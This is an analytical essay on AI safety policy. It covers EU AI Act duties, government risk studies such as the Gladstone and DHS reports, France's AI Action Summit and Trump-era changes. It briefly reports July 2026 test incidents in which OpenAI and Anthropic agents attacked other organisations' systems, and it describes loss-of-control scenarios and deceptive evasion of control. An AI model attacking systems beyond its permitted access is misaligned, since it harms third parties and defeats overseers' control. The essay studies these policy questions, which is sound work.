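The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It may lack jurisdiction. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Officials could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of models they were developing. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not apply when a model escapes before its developer has released it, which is one of the situations the experts fear most.

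### Why these rules outlasted the change of mood

Procedure explains much of why the duties survived. The Commission would have to propose repealing them, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of governments would have to agree. In Washington, Trump needed only a signature to rescind Biden's order, and in London, Starmer's promised bill never reached the British Parliament. But procedure cannot be the whole explanation, because European politicians chose to loosen other parts of the Act through the omnibus, which went from proposal to final text in about seven months.

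The EU delayed the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. For general-purpose models, the experts had helped to finish a usable Code a year before enforcement began, and most of the leading Western developers had signed it, which removed the best argument for delay. The stricter duties also applied to only a few very large companies, mostly American, so European businesses had less reason to oppose them than rules on hiring software or medical devices. These explanations are inferences from which rules changed, since no negotiator has said publicly why the frontier rules were not delayed.

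After ChatGPT, Parliament would almost certainly have written something about foundation models even without the experts, and rights groups and consumer advocates were pressing for it too. The experts' influence is easier to see in the details. Loss of control was absent from Parliament's list of risks in June 2023, appeared in the preamble of the final Act, and became one of four risks that the Code lists for companies to assess. Bengio and his colleagues drafted that part of the Code.

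## What did the risk studies that governments commissioned say, and who acted on them?

Several people who drafted Europe's Code of Practice, including Bengio, also worked on official studies of how dangerous advanced AI might become. Governments commissioned four sets of these studies, published between October 2023 and June 2024.

The British government released two papers in the week before the Bletchley summit. *Frontier AI* reviewed what the best models could do and how they might cause harm. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, looked further ahead in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials, to write a plan for preventing AI catastrophes, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). The Department of Homeland Security studied whether AI could help people make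 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The governments at Bletchley commissioned Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), first published as an interim version that May.

| Study | Requested by | Written by | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| British papers | The government itself, to inform the summit | Officials; eight outside specialists, including Bengio and Christiano, commented on the main paper | Published research, intelligence assessments and talks with more than 50 experts |
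| Gladstone report | The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation | Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall | Thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people |
| Homeland Security report | President Biden, in Executive Order 14110 | The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office | Consultation with AI companies, academics and model testers, as the order required |
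| International report | The governments at Bletchley | 75 contributors, chaired by Bengio | Published research |

The State Department asked for its study before ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that the Harris brothers had been briefing officials since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were serious but said that another office should deal with them. The brothers eventually found the nonproliferation bureau, which in October 2022 invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. Public records date the $250,000 contract to November 2022, but a statement quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* gives October.

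### How worried were the writers?

The Government Office for Science could not rule out that future AI might threaten humanity's existence, but it noted that many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. *Frontier AI* described two ways people could lose control. They might hand over so many decisions that they could not take them back, or AI systems might themselves act to gain influence. Officials could not tell whether the models helped more with biological weapons than a web search did, because researchers had not yet compared the two.

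Harris and colleagues at Gladstone were much more alarmed. They warned of "WMD-like" risks, meaning harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, and relied heavily on what people inside the leading companies told them. They asked some of these people how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, as Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The team admitted that these estimates were informal and probably biased. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* quotes a social media user who thought a Twitter poll would be more representative. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares most of the team's fears, wrote in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that the report would not convince an informed sceptic.

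The Government Office for Science had also interviewed people at the leading laboratories, but it was warier of what they said. It pointed out that many people who expected human-level AI to arrive soon had a commercial interest in saying so, since a reputation for powerful models attracts investment. This is a good reason to discount a chief executive's forecast, but a weaker one to discount a safety researcher's private complaint that their employer is careless. The Gladstone team had collected several such complaints.

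The Homeland Security report was narrower, concentrating on chemical and biological weapons, partly because the Department of Energy was preparing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological ones. It concluded that AI could make it easier for people to learn how to develop and deliver such weapons. Access to a laboratory was still an obstacle, though Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes that the report raised concerns about "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the department's WMD office, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that the work had left her "more sanguine". She thought that physically making a weapon remained hard and that the companies wanted to cooperate.

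### What they recommended and what followed

In *Frontier AI*, published on 26 October 2023, British officials recommended more research. A week later, Sunak founded the AI Safety Institute. His decision fit the recommendation, but the government had been funding safety research since the summer, so the paper probably justified a choice ministers had already made.

The Government Office for Science made no policy proposals. It built five scenarios for 2030 by combining different assumptions about AI's capabilities and safety, who controls it, how widely people use it, and relations between countries. It left out new government measures so that policymakers could test their own ideas against the scenarios. In one scenario, autonomous agents built by open-source developers in the late 2020s hijack other people's data and computers to complete their tasks. In the July 2026 incidents, the agents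 that attacked other organisations' systems belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gladstone's plan was the most ambitious. Its immediate measures included an observatory to monitor AI, temporary safety rules and tighter controls on the supply of chips. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license the most capable models, and would establish civil and criminal liability for harm. An international agency would eventually check that countries followed similar rules. TIME reported that developers would need permission to train models above one computing threshold and would be banned from training them above a higher one. The government would also consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights.

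The team based its example of a licensing system on "breakout time", the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a model as good as the current best. Regulators would choose limits that gave the authorities enough time to respond, and the example aimed for 18 months in the worst case. Mowshowitz lists its tiers as starting at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, with models in the top tier considered too dangerous to develop for now. An outside estimate put GPT-4, which had already been on sale for a year, at about 2.1 × 10^25, so it would have fallen into the top tier. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties starting at 10^25 operations, while Biden's order required only reports, starting at 10^26. Edouard Harris replied that the numbers illustrated the method and were not recommendations.

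The State Department confirmed that it had commissioned the work but said the report did not represent the government's views. It would not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to its list. When CNN asked about the plan, a White House spokesperson pointed to the executive order Biden had already signed. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs without "some kind of exogenous shock". The government did not create a licensing agency or set a training limit. It did restrict chip exports, but it had begun doing so before Gladstone started work.

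The team's commercial and political ties made the plan easier to dismiss. Gladstone sold briefings to officials and recommended that the government spend heavily on educating them. Beall had left the company to run a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that Gladstone had no part in the timing and had taken no outside funding.

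Homeland Security's recommendations were much more modest. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes proposals to keep data on what makes germs dangerous out of public databases and to set standards for unacceptable model answers. Others covered outside testing before release and protection for people who report problems. Callahan told Nover that the office was not asking for new legal powers at first, though she would have welcomed the return of security rules for chemical plants.

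The office finished the 24-page report in April 2024, and the department published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would "explore how to operationalize" the recommendations. Seven months later Trump rescinded the Biden order behind the report. By May 2026 the office no longer existed, and the department had divided its staff and money among other units, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). The report does not appear to have led to any binding rule. The US AI Safety Institute's agreements of August 2024 allowed the pre-release tests that the office had wanted, but Biden's order had already given testing work to NIST.

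### An international panel that recommended nothing

The international report had the broadest political backing. Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Some members were academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others were officials, including Britain's chief scientific adviser. The panel helped set the scope and commented on the full draft, but Bengio and the independent writers had the final say. Britain's AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat, and Bengio wrote that the British government had agreed the scientists should have "complete independence".

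The report assesses the risks and the technical methods for reducing them, but leaves policy to governments. It also records disagreements among contributors. Some expected AI progress to slow down, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely, and they disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI. The interim version has a separate section for differing views.

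This arrangement let American and Chinese nominees work on the same document without committing their governments to anything. The group also included critics of the catastrophic-risk experts. Deborah Raji was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic of forecasts about AI catastrophe, was a senior adviser alongside Russell and Christiano. This mix makes the group's conclusions harder to dismiss as the opinion of one network.

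This left governments with no proposal to accept or reject. Ministers could cite the writers who expected rapid progress if they wanted to act, or the others if they wanted to wait. Loss of control, the experts' main concern, also became less prominent because it was one of 13 risks the interim version covered, along with copyright, privacy and the environment.

The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose rules that prove unnecessary, but those that wait for proof may act too late. The next edition, in February 2026, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The evidence of danger was stronger than when British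 officials had wondered whether a model was any better than a web search. But the report still recommended no policies, and it is hard to trace a law or budget to any of the three versions.

### Did governments need better evidence?

One explanation for the weak response is that the evidence was too uncertain to justify costly rules. In 2024, 17 researchers, including Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching measures. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor also argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill on frontier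 models in 2024 and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Gladstone's example is a good argument for caution in setting compute limits. A ban at 10^25 operations would have outlawed GPT-4 and many later models, which vast numbers of people have used without the kind of catastrophe the team feared. Harris replied that the numbers were only illustrative, but a regulator would have to choose real ones with little more evidence.

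Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for proof often serve to delay regulation, as they did when tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research. They also think the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. The absence of past disasters is also weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded.

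Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, the way a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process rules govern how developers work and often require them to document it, much as food companies must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

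Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The omission matters, but it does not make their argument wrong. The two groups' positions are closer than this criticism suggests, since the 17 also called for a registry and incident reporting, although they did not say what regulators should do about either. Casper and Bommasani had both helped write the international report, and Krueger had helped the British taskforce plan its research.

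Uncertain evidence explains fairly well why Gladstone's licensing plan failed, but not why Homeland Security's proposals achieved so little, since standard tests and protected reporting are ways of gathering evidence. Deliberate delay may explain some of the opposition to the California bill, but there is little sign that anyone used a demand for proof to block the four studies. The State Department disowned Gladstone's plan, and Homeland Security's proposals lost presidential backing and then the office behind them. Sunak came closest to using uncertainty as a reason for delay when he said he could not write laws for something the government did not fully understand. But he was also funding research, and his government could have required companies to share their test results while it learned.

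Commissioning studies and adopting process rules did not go together either. Casper and colleagues found that by February 2025 Britain had adopted only one of the 15 measures, setting up an AI institute. The EU, which had commissioned none of these studies on its own, had adopted nine in full and five in part.

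## Why did France hold a summit about action instead of safety?

While the British government responded to ChatGPT by hiring people to look for dangerous abilities in AI models, the French government wanted to know how France could catch up with the companies that built them.

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, the French prime minister set up a committee on generative AI and gave it six months to advise on national strategy. The culture ministry's announcement listed ChatGPT, faked videos and cloned voices among the advances that had surprised the country (Ministère de la Culture, 2023). Ministers described all this as a matter of industrial and cultural sovereignty, and asked for better training, investment in French innovation and rules against abuses. So ChatGPT was a shock in Haas's sense in Paris too, but there it raised doubts about France's position in the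 world economy.

Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired the committee, which became known as the AI Commission. Aghion is an economist who studies how innovation drives growth, and he shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Bouverot, an engineer and former company head, chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities. They and 13 other members heard from about 600 people and delivered their report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), in March 2024.

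### A diagnosis about growth

The commission estimated AI's possible effect on French productivity from the effects of earlier technologies. If AI matched electricity in 1920s Europe, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it matched the American digital boom of the late 1990s, the gain would be 0.8 points. After ten years, the economy would be €250 billion to €420 billion larger, roughly the value added by all of French industry. The gain in growth would end once every firm had adopted the technology, unless AI also sped up invention, which the commission thought possible but could not quantify.

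These benefits would go mainly to countries that mastered AI, and France was behind. American investment in AI was 20 times larger, or three to four times larger after adjusting for the size of the economy. Aghion told parliament that countries that had stayed out of past technological revolutions ended up poorer and dominated by others (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). He wanted all parties to treat AI as a national cause, like defence. At the same hearing, Bouverot said France had noticed the risks of social media too late and should not repeat the mistake. American senators had drawn the same lesson in 2023, but the commission added that Europe had also invested too little.

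It proposed public spending of about €5 billion a year for five years. The largest items in its costings were €7.7 billion for a European chip industry, €5.5 billion for digital public services and €3.6 billion for investment in technology companies and business transformation. It allotted €15 million to evaluating AI systems, about one euro in every 1,800. The commission was less indifferent to evaluation than that share suggests, because testing models costs far less than making chips and it expected private auditors to do some of the work. Still, Sunak had committed several times €15 million to his taskforce.

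### How the commission answered the warnings

In the first part of its report, titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", the commission wrote that "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity". It regarded existential threats as hypothetical, with the possibility that they might never materialise, and wrote that they "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI".

The experts feared later systems, and few had said that the AI of 2024 would end humanity. The commission agreed with them about later systems more than its tone suggests. It expected machines to surpass people in a growing number of areas, though gradually and on an uncertain timescale. Yet the bad future it described had information bubbles, displaced workers and a few companies taking most of the wealth. It did not explain how people would stay in charge of systems more capable than themselves, and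 it seems to have assumed that gradual progress would leave time to adapt.

The commission was also careless with the experts' documents. It described the extinction statement of May 2023 but cited the pause letter in the footnote, and it counted 60 signatories where Roose had counted more than 350. The campaign group Pause IA pointed out the confusion in its *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report* and accused the commission of mocking the warnings without scientific justification. The accusation is only partly fair. The commission compared fear of AI with the old belief that fast trains would blind their passengers, but it added that railways had caused serious accidents and that governments had needed to respond.

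It did cite evidence for its claim that generative AI did not appear to make biological, chemical or physical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. The evidence was a RAND study published that year, which covered only biological attacks and the models of the time, but British officials had lacked even that comparison a few months earlier.

Opinion polls gave the commission another reason to take the subject seriously. It reported that 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development, and treated this mostly as a fear to be calmed through training and public debate.

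### Did business interests decide the answer?

Several members had a stake in the outcome. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI. Cédric O, the former digital minister, had helped him resist strict rules on foundation models in the EU's AI Act, and later told a National Assembly inquiry under oath that he had co-founded the company. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joëlle Barral worked for Google DeepMind.

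Some of the recommendations suited these employers. Meta and Mistral both published models that anyone could download, and the commission wanted France to support open models. Mistral also needed money and computing power, and the commission proposed a €10 billion investment fund, with €3 billion from the state, and a tax credit for companies that rented computing power in France.

Other recommendations are harder to explain this way. The commission asked competition authorities to act against the dominance of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing, which was against Google's interest. It also wanted developers to be open about their training data, and it proposed an international body that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. A lobby for lighter regulation would not normally ask for that. Mistral might have gained from curbs on the American companies,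 but it had announced a partnership with Microsoft a couple of weeks before the report came out.

The economic argument came more from Aghion than from any company. He had long argued that dominant firms eventually slow growth by keeping newcomers out, and the report applies the same reasoning to AI. Members from outside technology companies also included Franca Salis-Madinier of the CFDT, a large trade union confederation, and Gaël Varoquaux, a public researcher. The report has a long passage on involving workers in decisions about AI. Workers had no representative on the British taskforce's advisory board.

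The business interests therefore probably influenced the advice on open models and investment, but the government had already framed the question. The panel's mandate was to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", and even a panel with no commercial ties would have struggled to answer that with a plan for testing models for loss of control. The government also picked the members, choosing LeCun, the best-known critic of the experts' diagnosis, and nobody known for work on catastrophic risk. Ministers in London had done the reverse, recruiting heavily from one network. Both cases fit a possibility Haas also allowed for, that leaders listen to advice that serves aims they already have.

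### From the report to the summit

The commission thought talk of existential risk had dominated the Bletchley summit, while France had also spoken up for AI's benefits. It recommended using the next summit, which France was due to host, to found a World AI Organization. States would hold half the seats, with the rest going to researchers, companies, public-interest bodies and local authorities. The organisation would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and set binding standards. The commission also suggested making progress on AI for the common good, open innovation, the future of work, and safe and secure systems.

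President Macron put Bouverot in charge of organising the summit in the same month as the report, according to AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations. Five working groups started that summer, on themes very nearly the same as the commission's five proposals. Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* lists the themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

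Safety had been the whole purpose of the Bletchley summit, but it was only part of one of the AI Action Summit's five tracks. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* still listed trusted AI first among its priorities, as a continuation of the work at Bletchley and Seoul. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's national cybersecurity agency, led the trusted AI track and wrote in the kit that safety and security were central to trust. In his view, Bletchley had begun to build a scientific consensus, and the next steps were open technical tools and common standards. This was a respectable programme for safety engineers, but it left out the question of what governments should do if a model turned out to be too dangerous to release.

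France did found an institute for evaluating AI, though late and on a modest scale. The think tank Institut Montaigne's *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* had warned that France was falling behind countries that had announced safety institutes in 2023. It proposed an evaluation centre in 2024 that could later become an authority established by law. The commission had advised against giving the work to a single French "AI Safety Office", because regulators in each sector would then learn less about AI. On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, the government created the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA). It coordinates four existing public bodies, including Poupard's old agency and the computer science institute Inria, under the prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry. It has no separate legal status and cannot compel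 a company to hand over a model.

### What governments announced in Paris

Heads of government, company chiefs and campaigners met at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, in a summit co-chaired by Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. The day before, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres and some of it from the United Arab Emirates. He compared this with Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that Trump had presented at the White House in January. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU would aim to mobilise €200 billion. These sums were mostly promises by companies and investors, and were far larger than anything the summit offered for safety.

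The summit also launched a foundation for public interest AI, a project led by Martin Tisné, a member of the commission. The commission had proposed an international fund for the same purpose with €500 million a year. That matches the foundation's planned €2.5 billion over five years, which a deputy asked Bouverot about at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee. The foundation had about $400 million at its launch.

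The World AI Organization did not materialise. The summit's working group on governance had 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* says the group met for seven months and tried to map what needed governing and where its members agreed. A report from Parliament's science office, *Synthèse IA génératives* by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, analysed about ten projects for world governance and addressed five of its 18 recommendations to the summit. But no treaty negotiations followed.

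The summit's final statement sets six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Safety appears in the second, where governments said AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement also praises the two earlier summits and notes the promises companies made there. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris meeting, and several did so in the final days before it, but checking them was not one of the six priorities.

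ThePrint counted 58 countries as signatories, plus the EU and the African Union. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* gives 61 countries, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories in all. The counts presumably differ because some governments joined late. China signed, though it had not signed the governments' declaration in Seoul. The United States and Britain, which had led the way on safety institutes, did not sign.

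### Why Washington and London refused

Vice President JD Vance gave the American view on the second day. He told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He objected that European rules on data protection and online platforms burdened American companies, and cautioned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian states. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would help workers instead of replacing them.

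Vance said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This was especially bad for the experts, because the chief executives' agreement that AI was dangerous had made them more credible in 2023, and Vance treated that agreement as a reason for suspicion. Deborah Raji, from the other end of the political spectrum, had made a similar point about licensing.

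The American government did not publicly explain its refusal in detail. Press reports mentioned objections to the wording on multilateral cooperation and inclusion, and those objections would fit the speech.

The British complaint was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Britain signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The stated reason is plausible, since a government that had built its policy around testing for weapons risks could well find the statement thin. It was also convenient, because Starmer was preparing for his first meeting with President Trump at the White House later that month. Britain had signed the vague declarations of Bletchley and Seoul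 without demanding more clarity, and when it refused to sign in Paris, its ministers did not propose a stronger text.

### A missed opportunity or a wider agenda?

The experts were dismayed. Bengio, whose international report the organisers had included in the summit's programme, said governments had missed a chance to take seriously the risks that might soon arise. Russell, who leads an association for safe and ethical AI that had met in Paris a few days earlier, accused governments of negligence. Amodei of Anthropic thanked the French hosts but called the summit a missed opportunity. He thought AI systems might soon be like a new country full of highly intelligent people, and wanted more urgency about security risks, economic disruption and keeping democracies ahead of autocracies. Keeping democracies ahead is an argument for building faster, so Amodei disagreed with Vance less than Bengio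 did.

France defended its summit by arguing that Bletchley had been too narrow. A member of the summit's steering committee wrote in Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* that France had chosen to promote open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion, and that the organisers had consulted widely through working groups and open calls for ideas. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the summit had been an immense success. It was in some ways more inclusive than Bletchley. Its statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, a large developing country co-chaired the meeting, and work and the environment got the attention that trade unions and campaigners had found lacking in 2023.

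But those campaigners were not persuaded. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* welcomed the idea of public interest AI but doubted it could succeed while a few large companies controlled the market. Kak and Myers West expected better ideas to come from outside the summit than from inside it. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found agreement that there had been more room for competing visions of AI, but no guarantee that these would prevail. It also found concern about a push for deregulation.

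Inclusion was also only one of the French government's motives. In an undated memo, the French foreign ministry says that France sought to widen the agenda beyond risks. It also lists promoting French expertise abroad and shaping standards that favour French companies among the priorities of France's AI diplomacy. The wider agenda can explain why safety shared the programme with four other subjects, but not why governments said so little about safety in the part devoted to it, just after their own scientific report had described the dangers at length.

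### How much did Paris decide before Trump's election?

The French were already talking about action before Americans elected Trump on 5 November 2024. In March, Stéphane Piednoir, one of the two senators who chaired the hearing of Aghion and Bouverot, hoped that better public understanding of AI would mean less science fiction and more action. Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024) appeared in July. By the time of the election, Macron had appointed Bouverot, the five groups had been working for months, and the governance group had held its first meetings.

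The Seoul summit of May 2024 had already diluted the theme by dropping "safety" from its name and adding innovation and inclusion as themes alongside safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a marked shift from both earlier summits to a message of optimism and opportunity, but Seoul had moved partway in that direction.

Vance's speech came too late to change the statement's wording. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that by 7 February, four days before he spoke, EU governments already had the text for adoption, with a minor update to its title. Diplomats may have softened the drafts in January in the hope of an American signature, but they kept the words on inclusion and sustainability that the new administration was most likely to dislike.

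France therefore chose the subject, and had mostly done so before Trump's election. A Harris administration, however, would very probably have signed, since Biden's government had signed in Bletchley and Seoul and had gathered the world's safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain would then have found it hard to refuse alone. The experts would also have had an American delegation to argue for them in Paris, instead of one that called their subject a distraction. Trump probably also prompted some of the investment contest, given how directly Macron compared his own figures with Stargate. Washington was only partly to blame for the experts' defeat in Paris, since the commission had argued against their priorities a year earlier.

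### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and replaced "action" with "impact" in the title. Its organisers grouped the programme under people, planet and progress, and one of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the closing declaration. They could all do so because its commitments were voluntary and general. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

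The New Delhi summit therefore continued the shift away from safety that France had begun, with development in poorer countries now more prominent than European competitiveness. The United States signed the declaration, but the summit did not return to Bletchley's safety agenda. Bengio's group had published the second edition of its report earlier that month, and governments again let companies decide what to do about the risks it described.

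## What did the Trump administration remove in 2025, and what did it keep?

Trump had already cancelled the main American rule on AI safety when Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about the subject. But over the rest of 2025, Trump's officials kept more of the safety experts' work than Vance's speech suggested.

| Subject | Removed or reversed | Kept or recast |
|---|---|---|
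| Duties on developers | Compulsory reports on the largest models and computing clusters | Voluntary agreements that let the government test models |
| The institute at NIST | "Safety" in its name and declared purpose | Tests for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons |
| Biosecurity | Biden's instructions on screening orders for synthetic DNA | A proposal for stricter screening, with enforcement |
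| Chip exports | A worldwide licensing system | Export controls aimed at rivals |

### Three days in January

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day of his inauguration. His revocation order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), lists 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration, inflation and climate policy, not AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the AI order, accusing it of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas, but there is no sign that anyone considered the order's reporting duty on its own merits.

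That duty ended with the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but had not finished it. The underlying powers remained, however. The Defense Production Act was still law, and in March Trump told the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, the basis for Biden's planned cloud rules, was still in effect.

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, printed in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and gave three presidential advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The advisers also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim. Officials could therefore keep anything they found useful. For example,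 Biden's order of 14 January on building AI data centres stayed in force until Trump replaced it with his own on 23 July, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

### From institute to center

The administration kept the US AI Safety Institute after the review but renamed it. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

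The same statement gave the center duties much like the institute's. The center would stay inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for abilities that might threaten national security. It would be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, the role Biden had given the institute in October 2024. It also gained new tasks, such as comparing American and foreign models and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

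Lutnick told the testers to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's order had also mentioned models that evade human control through deception, but Lutnick's statement did not. Its closest item concerned backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of America's adversaries. The center's declared mission therefore included looking for hidden behavior in Chinese models, but not explicitly in American ones.

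### The AI Action Plan

The action plan came out on 23 July at an event that the hosts of the All-In Podcast helped organise. One host, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who had become Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2025) reported that the audience stood and cheered as Vance came on stage. He said, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders."

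Much of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is about removing rules, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. But Sacks and his co-signatories, Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". They proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced a given answer. Control research seeks to keep a system within limits even if it misbehaves, and robustness research makes systems harder for attackers to manipulate. The experts had worked on all three for years. The plan's reason for funding this research was that commanders cannot rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake.

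The plan also acknowledged that the most powerful models might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAISI would lead tests for these risks in partnership with the developers, and federal agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to do the work. The section on these risks did not mention AI escaping human control.

The biosecurity proposals were the strictest. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous germ and whether the customer is genuine. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that make both checks, with enforcement rather than "voluntary attestation". Suppliers would also share data so that a customer refused by one could not simply go to another.

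People close to the experts were pleased with these passages. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the sections on weapons risks, interpretability and standards. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the research programme "great to see", though he wanted the government to add neglected subjects such as how several AI agents behave together (IAPS). But the plan was a list of recommendations without a budget, and no developer had to submit a model for testing. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector.

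### The case against the experts

Sacks gave the fullest account of the administration's reasoning at the end of May, in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. He accepted that AI might grow into a superintelligence beyond human control and said he thought about it all the time. But he put the risk of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30% and considered the existential risk much smaller. He argued that the United States could lose the race if American companies had to follow safety rules that their Chinese competitors ignored.

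Applied in reverse, Haas's theory would predict that experts lose influence when leaders feel certain. Sacks was openly uncertain about superintelligence, but he thought another risk was more pressing and distrusted the people who offered to help with the risk from superintelligence.

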